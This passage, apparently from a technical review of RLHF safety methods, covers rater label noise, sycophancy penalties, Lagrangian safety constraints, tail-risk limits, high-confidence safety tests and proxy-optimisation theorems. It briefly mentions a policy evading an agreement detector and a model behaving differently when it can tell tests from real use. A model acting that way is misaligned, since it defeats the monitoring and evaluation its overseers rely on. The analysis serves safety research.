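*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models raters' mistakes. If p is the chance that a response would win with error-free labels and f is the chance that the label is flipped, the response wins in the data with probability (1 − f) · p + f · (1 − p). Earlier corrections used one f for the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues estimate f for each pair of responses from their lengths, how predictable their text is, and how strongly the model favours one over the other. When the estimate exceeds one half, training can reverse the label.

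Their guarantee requires accurate estimates of f, and the labels alone may not be enough to determine f. If C beats A 60% of the time, raters may prefer C, or A may have its true lead of 2 with labels that flip 63% of the time. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so choosing between them requires outside evidence, such as answers that experts have checked.

Changing how developers ask for feedback could prevent some errors. Wu suggests recording raters' confidence, checking their choices for consistency and having them state their criteria before they choose. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the responses, since that person may share a mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. Neither paper tests its idea. For AI judges, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes warning the judge about a particular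 bias, or having it criticise its own verdict and judge again. Its tests include wrong answers with invented citations, and pairs in which the wrong answer has polished formatting and the correct one is in plain text.

If a bias remains, a developer can penalise the behaviour it encourages. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps the optimal policy from being more sycophantic than the reference policy. In the four-response example, when the proxy reward for C is 3, the penalty is 1.40 at β = 0.5. C's share falls from 79% to 19%, its share under the reference policy, and average true reward rises from 0.38 to 1.47. The penalty guarantees only that sycophancy doesn't rise above the reference policy's level, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, which the policy may learn to evade.

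Assisted judging gives raters tools or information to check what they could not check alone. The corrected reading experiment supports this, since accuracy rose once the policy and the reward model could both see the whole story. But an assistant that shares the raters' misconceptions would leave their labels wrong in the same direction. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of prompts also helped, by preventing the late collapse in accuracy. That works for school mathematics, where somebody can supply the answer.

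## What does adding a safety constraint guarantee?

A developer can use a cost model, separate from the reward, to rate how harmful each response is. The language model is then trained to maximise the reward while keeping the average harm rating at or below a set limit. The exact solution meets this limit by construction. But the average can stay within the limit even if a few responses are extremely harmful, and most convergence proofs don't cover the final model, which is usually the one developers deploy.

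### From a limit to a penalty

Let c(x, y) be the cost of a response and d the limit. The constrained problem is to

maximise the KL-regularised objective J(π), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d.

The usual method charges a price λ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of average cost above the limit. This gives the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (E[c] − d) = E[r − λc] − β · E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + λd.

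For a fixed λ, the last term is a constant, and the rest is the KL-regularised objective with r − λc as the reward. The best policy is therefore the familiar closed form with that reward:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x).

(A developer who prefers a hard limit on the KL divergence can treat β as the multiplier for that limit.)

So some hand-set penalty would have produced the same policy, but the constraint adds a way to find that penalty from a stated limit. In the four-response example, suppose raters judge helpfulness alone and the dangerous answer, D, gets a reward of 3. At β = 0.5, the unconstrained optimum gives D 17% of the time, as before. If D has a cost of 1, the other responses have a cost of 0, and the limit d is 0.01, then D can make up at most 1% of answers. The multiplier λ that achieves this is 1.49. A developer who guessed a penalty of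 1 would get D 2.6% of the time. If the reward for D were 4, a fixed penalty of 1.49 would produce D 6.9% of the time, while the 1% limit would lead to a λ of 2.49.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show how to find λ before any training. Putting π_λ back into the Lagrangian gives the dual function

g(λ) = β · E[ln Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · (c(x, y) − d))/β)].

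This function is convex, and its slope is d minus the average cost of π_λ. It is therefore lowest where the average cost equals the limit d, or at λ = 0 if the limit makes no difference. Finding this minimum takes only scored samples from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and then needed to train the policy only once. But if the samples miss a rare harmful response with a high reward, the estimated λ will be too low.

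### Where the zero comes from

An absolute limit needs a cost scale with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone do not provide. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, the work that brought constraints into RLHF, solved this with extra labels. Their raters first marked each response as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The cost model's loss on a pair, with y_w now the more harmful response, was

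−ln σ(c(y_w) − c(y_l)) − ln σ(s_w · c(y_w)) − ln σ(s_l · c(y_l)),

where s is +1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The last two terms push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

If the labels follow the logistic curve, raters would call a response with a cost of 0 harmful half of the time. That rate falls to 27% at a cost of −1 and to 1% at a cost of −4.6. Requiring the average cost to be at most zero is therefore not a strict standard, and Dai and colleagues included an adjustable offset to tighten it.

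Huang and colleagues require the new policy to be safer than the reference policy by a given margin. Any constant added to all the costs for a prompt then cancels, so the cost scale doesn't need a fixed zero point. But the constraint guarantees only an improvement, which may not be enough if the reference policy is dangerous.

During training, Dai and colleagues alternated between updating the policy on r − λc and updating λ, which rose when the average cost was above the limit and fell when it was below. They applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, adding prompts from people who tried to provoke harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness improved. Raters also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67%) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

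None of the seven fixed penalty weights tested, from 0.01 to 100, did as well as the adjusted λ. In theory, the right fixed weight gives the same optimum, so either none of the seven was close enough to that weight or adjusting λ helped the training process.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the ranking term can overwhelm the safe/harmful labels when each prompt has many responses, and trains its cost model on absolute labels alone. But the loss above includes the labels again for every pair, so the label terms grow along with the ranking terms. Dai and colleagues also tried using a plain safety classifier to supply the costs and found that it reduced harm much less.

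No theorem guarantees their measured 2.45%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet its constraint, and adds a test on held-out data to provide one.

### When no penalty gives the right model

The Lagrangian method relies on strong duality, meaning that the lowest value of g(λ) equals the highest J that any policy within the limit can reach. This holds when every distribution is allowed and some policy is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The proof uses the fact that a mixture of two policies is also a policy. Its average cost is the average of their costs, and its J is at least the average of theirs.

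A neural network may not be able to represent the mixture. Suppose training can reach only three models, and the limit on average cost is 0.

| Model | J | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 1 |
| Timid | 0 | −1 |
| Balanced | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The balanced model is the best one that meets the limit. With a penalty λ, the bold model scores 1 − λ, the timid model scores λ, and the balanced model scores 0.3 + 0.1λ. The bold model scores highest when λ is below 0.5 and the timid model when λ is above it, so the balanced model does not score highest at any penalty. The lowest value of the dual function is 0.5, while the best J within the limit is 0.3.

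A method that keeps adjusting λ would switch between the bold and timid models. If it spent half its time on each, the average J would be 0.5 and the average cost would be 0, which looks like success. But if training stopped at the bold model, the developer would deploy a model that breaks the limit.

### The average of training and the last model

Many proofs for primal–dual methods, which update the policy and λ in turn, concern exactly this kind of average. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, start by training a DPO model on helpfulness comparisons. They then solve the closed form for the cost,

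c(x, y) = [r(x, y) − β · ln(π_λ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − β · ln Z_λ(x)] / λ,

and fit the policy directly to the cost comparisons, with the first model supplying the differences in reward. After each of K rounds, raters label fresh responses as safe or unsafe, and λ moves according to the estimated average cost. The output is a random choice from the K policies, each equally likely.

They prove that, with high probability, this output's shortfall on J and its excess over the cost limit are each at most a constant times 1/√K plus an error term. Part of the error comes from estimating costs with finitely many labels. The rest consists of four coverage terms, which measure how well the helpfulness and cost datasets each cover the responses of the constrained optimum and the responses of the K policies that training passes through. A developer can't know the responses of those K policies in advance.

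The coverage terms also include a factor that grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs. For 20-token responses to a single prompt, that factor is more than 10^47, so the bound is vacuous for a real language model. A second version of the algorithm removes the coverage terms by collecting comparisons during training and favouring poorly covered responses. The number of new comparisons must still be large compared with the number of possible pairs. Du and colleagues leave the theory for neural networks open. In their experiments, one version fixed λ at a value between 1 and 4.

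A developer could obtain the guaranteed behaviour by storing all K models and drawing one at random for each response, but developers usually deploy a single model from the end of training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains why ordinary updates may never settle on a single model with that behaviour. When costs are too high, λ rises and the policy becomes more cautious. Then λ falls and the policy becomes less cautious again. In the simplest problems of this type, each cycle is larger than the last.

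The paper's demonstration has two responses. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3. The limit of 0 on average cost therefore allows the first response at most 30% of the time, which is also its share under the reference policy. With β = 0.05, the correct multiplier is λ = 1. The first response's share is very sensitive to this value. Under the closed form, it would be 76% at λ = 0.9 and 5% at λ = 1.1. Ordinary updates kept oscillating in this example.

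The optimistic method bases each update on a prediction of the next step. In the language-model experiments, it replaced the latest gradient for λ with twice that gradient minus the previous one. Li and colleagues prove that if the policy can be any distribution and each update is exact, an upper bound on the distance from the current policy and multiplier to the solution shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The bound applies to the last policy, without averaging. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a reference policy that gives every response at least some minimum probability.

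For neural networks, the theorem guarantees only that training approaches a neighbourhood of the solution, and a policy in that neighbourhood may still exceed the limit. The neighbourhood's size depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability of any response, which for 20-token responses is at most about 10^−94. The theorem also assumes that some policy the network can represent is strictly below the limit. This condition alone doesn't ensure that a suitable multiplier exists. In the three-model example, the timid model satisfies it, but no multiplier leads to the right answer.

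A guarantee for the last model does not cover earlier ones, which developers may show to raters or test on users. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for conversations of no fixed length, but primal-dual methods can break the safety limit while λ adjusts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prevent this by adding the logarithm of the remaining safety margin to the objective. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin approaches zero, which steers the policy away from the limit, and conservative step sizes keep each update from crossing it.

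With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs meets the limit on average cost, if the starting policy meets it with some room to spare. In tests, the algorithm's average cost stayed below the limit throughout, while a primal–dual method repeatedly exceeded the limit but came closer to the best reward. The bound on the number of human judgements includes a term proportional to the fifth power of the number of parameters. For a billion parameters and a target error of 0.1, that term is about 10^52, ignoring constants.

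### What an average allows

A model can meet its limit on average cost, as the theorems guarantee, and still produce severely harmful responses. If 99.9% of its responses have a cost of −1 and 0.1% have a cost of +900, the average is −0.099, which satisfies a limit of 0. A service that gives a million responses a day would then produce about 1,000 severely harmful ones. Mildly harmful responses can also be common under the same limit. If 99% of responses have a cost of 0.01 and the other 1% have a cost of −1, the average is −0.0001.

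More generally, if every response has a cost of at least −m, limiting the average cost to 0 still allows a fraction of up to m/(m + t) of responses to have a cost of t or more. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) similarly proves that when costs cannot be negative, limiting the average to μ still permits failures, meaning costs above a threshold τ, at any rate below μ/τ.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the problem safety compensation, because very safe responses offset unsafe ones in the average. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer, because the constraint was already satisfied and training could focus on helpfulness.

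The table applies four kinds of constraint to the model with the 0.1% of disasters.

| Constraint | Value for this model | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost is at most 0 | −0.099 | Yes |
| At most 1% of responses cost more than 0 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Average cost of the worst 1% is at most 0 | 89.1 | No |
| No response costs more than 0 | 900 | No |

### Limiting how often harm occurs

A constraint on the probability of harm limits how often harm occurs, but not how severe it is. In theory, the duality results still apply, because the probability of harm is the average of a cost function that equals 1 for harmful responses and 0 for all others. However, this function has no useful gradient for methods that differentiate through it.

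Entesari and Fazlyab face this problem when they try to keep a model from forgetting its safety training during fine-tuning. They take 5,000 prompts with safe answers and require that the log-probability of the safe answer fall by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts. To get a slope they can train on, they replace the yes-or-no count with a ramp that is never below it. With their main settings, the ramp is 10 times any fall in log-probability and zero for any rise, so they require the average fall to be at most 0.005, counting rises as zero. This again limits an average, but improvements on some prompts can't offset failures on others. The constraint covers the probabilities of the listed answers and doesn't directly limit harm in what the model writes.

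### Limiting the tail

The third row of the table uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of responses. A smaller α restricts the average to rarer and more extreme failures, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) prefers CVaR to a single quantile, which doesn't measure how severe the costs beyond it are. In the example, the 99th percentile of cost is −1, which doesn't reveal the disasters. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models on CVaR directly.

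A CVaR constraint requires samples from the tail of the cost distribution. A batch of 1,000 responses from the example model would contain no disaster 37% of the time, and the CVaR estimated from that batch would be −1. The cost model must also predict the size of extreme costs accurately, whereas a limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold only requires it to predict which side of the threshold each response's cost falls on.

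In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim to control the whole cost distribution. Their ideal is stochastic dominance, in which every quantile of the new policy's cost is no higher than the same quantile for the reference policy. This would guarantee that CVaR doesn't rise at any α. But the constraint they train with adds up only the improvements and requires the total to exceed a threshold. If the reference policy's responses always cost 0, the example model's total is 0.999, and it would be the same if its disasters cost 9 million each. Giving more weight to the upper quantiles rewards improvements there, but still doesn't penalise a worse tail. In experiments, the method did produce less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on prompts from a different benchmark.

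### Limiting every response

Dai and colleagues originally wanted to limit the cost of every response, but limited the average instead because it was easier to train. Peng and colleagues return to the stricter goal by replacing the cost c with max(c, 0), so that safe responses count as zero. The average of this new cost is zero only if harmful responses have zero probability. That average is 0.9 in the table's example. Their algorithm trains on helpfulness alone for the safe responses in a batch and adds the cost penalty for the unsafe ones.

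With a KL penalty, the optimum gives every response nonzero probability at any finite λ. The constraint therefore holds exactly only in the limit as λ goes to infinity, which no real training run reaches.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) enforces the limit while the model is writing. Its method, InferenceGuard, starts each response with a safety budget and subtracts each token's cost as it is generated. Exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty, so any policy with a finite expected penalty stays within budget with probability 1. The argument requires costs that are never negative, so that later text can't make up for earlier harm, and a cost model that can judge unfinished responses. There must also be some way to finish within the budget.

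The practical version uses a large finite penalty and searches a limited number of continuations, guided by a learned estimate. Ji and colleagues measured a safety rate of 91.04% when they applied it to Alpaca-7B, and 100% for a model already trained with Safe RLHF. About one in 11 of the Alpaca-7B responses was therefore still unsafe, although the method's theorem guarantees that almost none will be.

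All these constraints limit the score from a cost model, so they don't limit harm that the model misses. Dai and colleagues report that their final cost model correctly classified about 86% of test responses as safe or harmful. In the four-response example, suppose the dangerous answer has two equally likely wordings and the cost model recognises only one of them. With the same 1% limit, the exact optimum gives the recognised wording 1% of the time and the other wording 9% of the time. The measured average cost is exactly at its limit, but the true rate of dangerous answers is 10%, ten times the limit.

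## Can a statistical test certify that a trained model is safe?

A statistical test can certify that a trained model's average harm score is below a stated limit on a stated population of prompts, whether or not training went well. The developer trains the model, scores its responses to prompts kept out of training, and deploys it only if the scores show with high confidence that the average is below the limit. But a few thousand test prompts cannot show that a serious harm is rare enough for a service with a billion users.

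### Train first, then test

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), set out the general design. They call it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, for which zero or less is acceptable, and a tolerance δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

P(g(returned model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

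where the probability is over the random data that the algorithm receives. It usually works in three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate model on the first part.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise report "no solution found".

An algorithm that always reports "no solution found" meets this definition, as *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out. The design therefore suits tasks where an existing system can stay in use if no candidate passes. Thomas and colleagues tested the design on insulin dosing in a simulator of human metabolism. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials,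 and it could improve on the original treatment with one to five months of data.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues apply the design to language models and call the result HC-RLHF. Here g is the model's average cost, as scored by a learned cost model, minus a limit d. Training follows Safe RLHF but aims below the limit, to make the candidate more likely to pass. The extra margin is twice the one that the test will apply, plus an allowance for noise in the training batches. The test then scores the candidate's responses to m held-out prompts and computes

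U = average cost + t · s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution (about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and large m). The candidate passes if U is at most d. With 4,000 responses and a standard deviation of 5, the added margin is 0.10. If d is 0, a candidate with a measured average of −0.2 passes. One with a measured average of −0.05 fails, although its true average may well be below zero.

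### A proof that ignores the optimiser

HC-RLHF can return a model that breaks the limit d only if the model's true average cost is above d and the upper confidence bound U on that cost is at or below d. U is then below the true average cost, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid. So HC-RLHF returns a model that breaks the limit with probability at most δ.

This argument does not depend on how the candidate was trained. The bound holds even if training stopped early or maximised a bad reward. The test measures the model that the developer actually trained, whereas an optimality theorem describes π*, which no developer has. However, passing the test does not show that the model is useful, since a model that refuses every request could pass easily.

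The developer must fix both the candidate and the cost model before looking at the test data. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates, each barely over the limit, on fresh prompts with δ = 0.1. There is an 88% chance that at least one passes. Dividing δ by 20 would restore the original guarantee.

The chance that a returned model breaks the limit can be much higher than δ. If 95% of candidates are barely over the limit and pass the test 10% of the time, while the other 5% are safe and always pass, then about two thirds of the returned models break the limit. The guarantee still holds, because most runs return nothing.

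### What the certificate covers

Like a training constraint on average cost, the certificate can miss rare, severe harms and any harm the cost model does not detect. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered.

HC-RLHF's cost scale also has no meaningful zero, because Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues drop Safe RLHF's safe/harmful labels and train the cost model only on comparisons. Adding 1 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but the candidate that averaged −0.2 would then average 0.8 and fail. The theorem holds for whatever cost model training produces, but a limit of 0 doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm.

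The formula for U is exact only if the average of the sampled costs follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem makes this a good approximation for large samples, unless harm is rare and extreme. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a cost of 11,000 and all the others have a cost of −1. The true average is 0.1, which is above the limit of 0. But 67% of samples of 4,000 responses don't include the costly response. In those samples every cost is −1, so U is −1 and the model passes. The error rate is therefore 67% instead of the intended 10%. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian".

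Hoeffding's inequality, which the HC-RLHF paper gives as an alternative, avoids this assumption but requires known limits on the costs. If the costs lie between −20 and 20, the margin for 4,000 responses is 0.68 instead of 0.10, and reducing it to 0.10 takes about 184,000 responses. In the disaster example, the margin would be 187, so no model could pass.

The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The HC-RLHF paper warns that harmful prompts may become more common after deployment, or that users may rephrase them to evade detection. If the candidate fails the test, the developer may go back to the base model. That model needs separate evidence that it is safe, because the theorem's definition of "safe" includes the result "no solution found".

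### What the experiments show

To check the guarantee, the team ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1, resampling 1,000 training examples each time. None of the returned models exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the trials were independent, this result would bound the failure rate at 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. They were not fully independent, because each run resampled the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the outcome would have been the same without it. The experiment suggests that the cautious training worked, but it didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

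Another experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, with 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. The team tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. The team ran each method only once per limit and acknowledges that one trial is too few to establish Safe RLHF's failure rate. A developer could add the same held-out test to Safe RLHF or any other training method.

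The team then used GPT-4 (GPT-4o mini, according to an appendix) to compare responses from the two Llama models. On 100 new prompts, the judge rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's less harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two models were equally harmless, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. On helpfulness, HC-RLHF won 55 to 30, which is stronger evidence of a difference. Such comparisons can show which model is safer, but not whether either is safe enough.

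### How many tests does a rare harm need?

A developer can certify how often harm occurs by counting harmful responses instead of averaging scores. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the probability that n independent tests produce none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence. If 4,000 tests, the size of HC-RLHF's safety set, produce no harmful responses, the upper limit is about 0.075%, or one in 1,300.

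OpenAI has more than one billion active users, according to CTV News. The table assumes one response per user per week and, for simplicity, that the tested rate applies to all these responses.

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Harmful responses per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
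| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A rate of 0.075% would mean 750,000 harmful responses a week. If the test covered only requests for dangerous help, and these made up one prompt in 1,000, the same rate would mean 750 a week. The test can't rule out this much harm, but its clean result doesn't imply that the model does it.

A model's failure rate has to be far below the limit for the model to have a good chance of passing. Suppose the limit is one failure in a million and the true rate is half that. The model would pass 3 million tests without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about one in 28 million. The developer could allow one failure, but would then need about 4.7 million tests.

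These figures assume that the tests are independent and that the judge recognises every harmful response. If the 4,000 prompts are 40 rewordings each of 100 requests, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike, there are only 100 independent tests and the limit is 3%. If the judge misses half of the harmful responses, the limit doubles. The figures also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may be false if it can distinguish the two.

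*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should change our beliefs. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the same result is strong evidence for the lower rate. Existing benchmarks can therefore be informative about common harms. For rare ones, Kaur recommends finding tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. If skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts do under the first pair of rates. An attack that works equally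 well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however often it succeeds.

### Estimating what the test is too small to see

A developer can also estimate the rate of a rare harm without waiting for it to occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much ordinary tests miss. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests without trying to get around its safeguards. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

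Their method, importance sampling, draws responses from a version of the model deliberately made unsafe by altering its internal activations. It then weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. In the four-response example, the optimum for the true rewards gives the dangerous answer, D, once in 820,000 responses. If an unsafe version gives D half the time, 1,000 samples from it are enough to estimate the original rate to within about 3%. In the team's experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

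The estimate is right on average if the unsafe version can produce every response that the original can. But if D has two wordings and the unsafe version almost never uses one of them, a typical estimate will leave that wording out and be too low, even though it looks precise.

Rare prompts are a separate problem from rare responses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test prompt's probability of producing harm, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but 34% of their forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were too low. The method also assumes that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language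 Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for such estimators that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

### Limiting expected risk instead

HC-RLHF either accepts a model or rejects it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe a method that can make an unsafe model usable by limiting how far it departs from a safe one. It starts from a safe policy whose average loss is already at most a tolerance α. The loss could be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. The new policy's probabilities are then capped at b times the safe policy's and rescaled:

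π_b(y | x) ∝ min(π_new(y | x), b · π_safe(y | x)).

In practice, the developer samples from the new policy and rejects some of the responses whose probability exceeds the cap.

In the four-response example where the proxy overrates D, the exact optimum at β = 0.5 gives D 17% of the time. Suppose the safe policy is the reference policy, which gives D 1% of the time, and the tolerance is 3%. A cap of b = 2.58 lowers D to exactly 3% and raises the correct answer, A, from 67% to 78%. Average true reward is 1.66, compared with 1.00 without the cap and 1.07 for the reference policy.

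The developer has to find b from recorded responses of the safe policy, each labelled with its loss. The method reweights these records to estimate the loss at each cap, and adds one imaginary response with the worst possible loss as a precaution. It raises b until the estimate would exceed α. Prinster and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

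where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced. With B = 1, α = 1% and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is about 2%. For a tolerance of one in a million, ε would have to be around a millionth or less for the guarantee to stay close to the target. The proof also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

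This expected loss is an average over the recorded data as well as over prompts and responses. Suppose the method picks a harmless policy for 90% of possible datasets and a policy that does harm 10% of the time for the rest. The expected rate of harm is 1%, which satisfies a tolerance of 1%, but one developer in ten deploys a model with ten times that rate. A Seldonian guarantee with δ = 0.05 and a limit of 1% would not allow this, because the rate may exceed the limit for at most 5% of datasets. It doesn't restrict how high the rate can be for those datasets, however. If the model were always harmful for that 5%, the expected rate could be nearly 6%. Neither guarantee implies the other, and neither protects a user whose prompt is unusually dangerous.

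Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on data selection and on the design of artificial sequences that mimic biological molecules, but not on harmful chatbot responses. In the sequence task, a 14-million-parameter language model without policy control soon broke the design constraints in more than 80% of its samples. Policy control limited these violations. At tolerances above 60%, the designs were also slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

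Like the counting test, this method needs far more data for much lower tolerances. With n equally weighted records, the imaginary response alone adds 1/(n + 1) to the estimated rate of harm. So 4,000 records are too few for a tolerance below 0.025%, and a tolerance of one in a million takes at least a million records. With fewer, the method falls back on the safe policy, whose safety it assumes.

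## Is optimising an incomplete objective itself the danger?

Better rewards, distance limits, cost constraints and statistical tests all aim to make optimisation safer, but some critics think optimisation itself is the problem. They argue that every objective people can write down or learn from data omits something people care about, and that the harder a system optimises the objective, the more it sacrifices what was omitted. Several papers prove versions of this claim, but the proofs concern optimisation pushed to its limit, and a KL-regularised model with a fixed β is not optimised that far.

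### Omitted features that share a resource

The best-known proof is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which describes the world by a list of features that people value. For a site that recommends content, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility rises with every feature, but raising any feature uses more of a limited resource, such as users' attention. The designer gives a robot a proxy for true utility that depends on only some of the features.

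Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted feature slightly without affecting the proxy, then raise the proxy by using the freed resource to increase a rewarded feature.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a true utility of 6.64. A robot rewarded only for happiness raises it to 4.25 and lets beauty fall to 0, so true utility ends at 4.25. That is a loss if both features started at 3, for a true utility of 6, but a gain if both started at 2, for a true utility of 4.

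Minimising an omitted feature therefore does not always lower true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem adds the assumption that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Under that assumption, true utility ends below any chosen level if the omitted feature can fall far enough. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, but the total would drop to −5.68.

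Neth finds two faults in this second theorem. It doesn't show that optimising the proxy does harm in a particular case unless the omitted feature's minimum is low enough. Its assumption also excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value, although optimising a proxy can do harm under those too. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The example meets this condition when both features start at 3, but not when they start at 2. Under Actual Balance, optimising the proxy eventually makes the world worse than it was, but this result doesn't determine how soon.

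Language models also face these trade-offs, since response length and readers' patience are limited. But the theorem requires the proxy to reach its highest possible value, and the KL-regularised optimum does not reach it. Suppose the reference policy produces the state with 3 of each feature 99% of the time and the state with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty 1% of the time. If the reward is happiness alone, the exact optimum produces the state with no beauty 11% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. The theorem describes what happens as β approaches zero, so a developer can't use it to determine which values of β are too low.

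### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, so a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Their agent knows its environment exactly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

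They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is a policy chosen without any information, such as an untrained network controlling a robot. The robot falls over and does little good or harm. The second is a highly capable agent that maximises a random reward function. It would rearrange the world arbitrarily and probably destroy most of what people value. Performance counts as catastrophic if it is below a threshold V, set between the values of the two baselines.

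To reach V, the proxy must contain at least

k(V, v) / a bits of information about the true reward.

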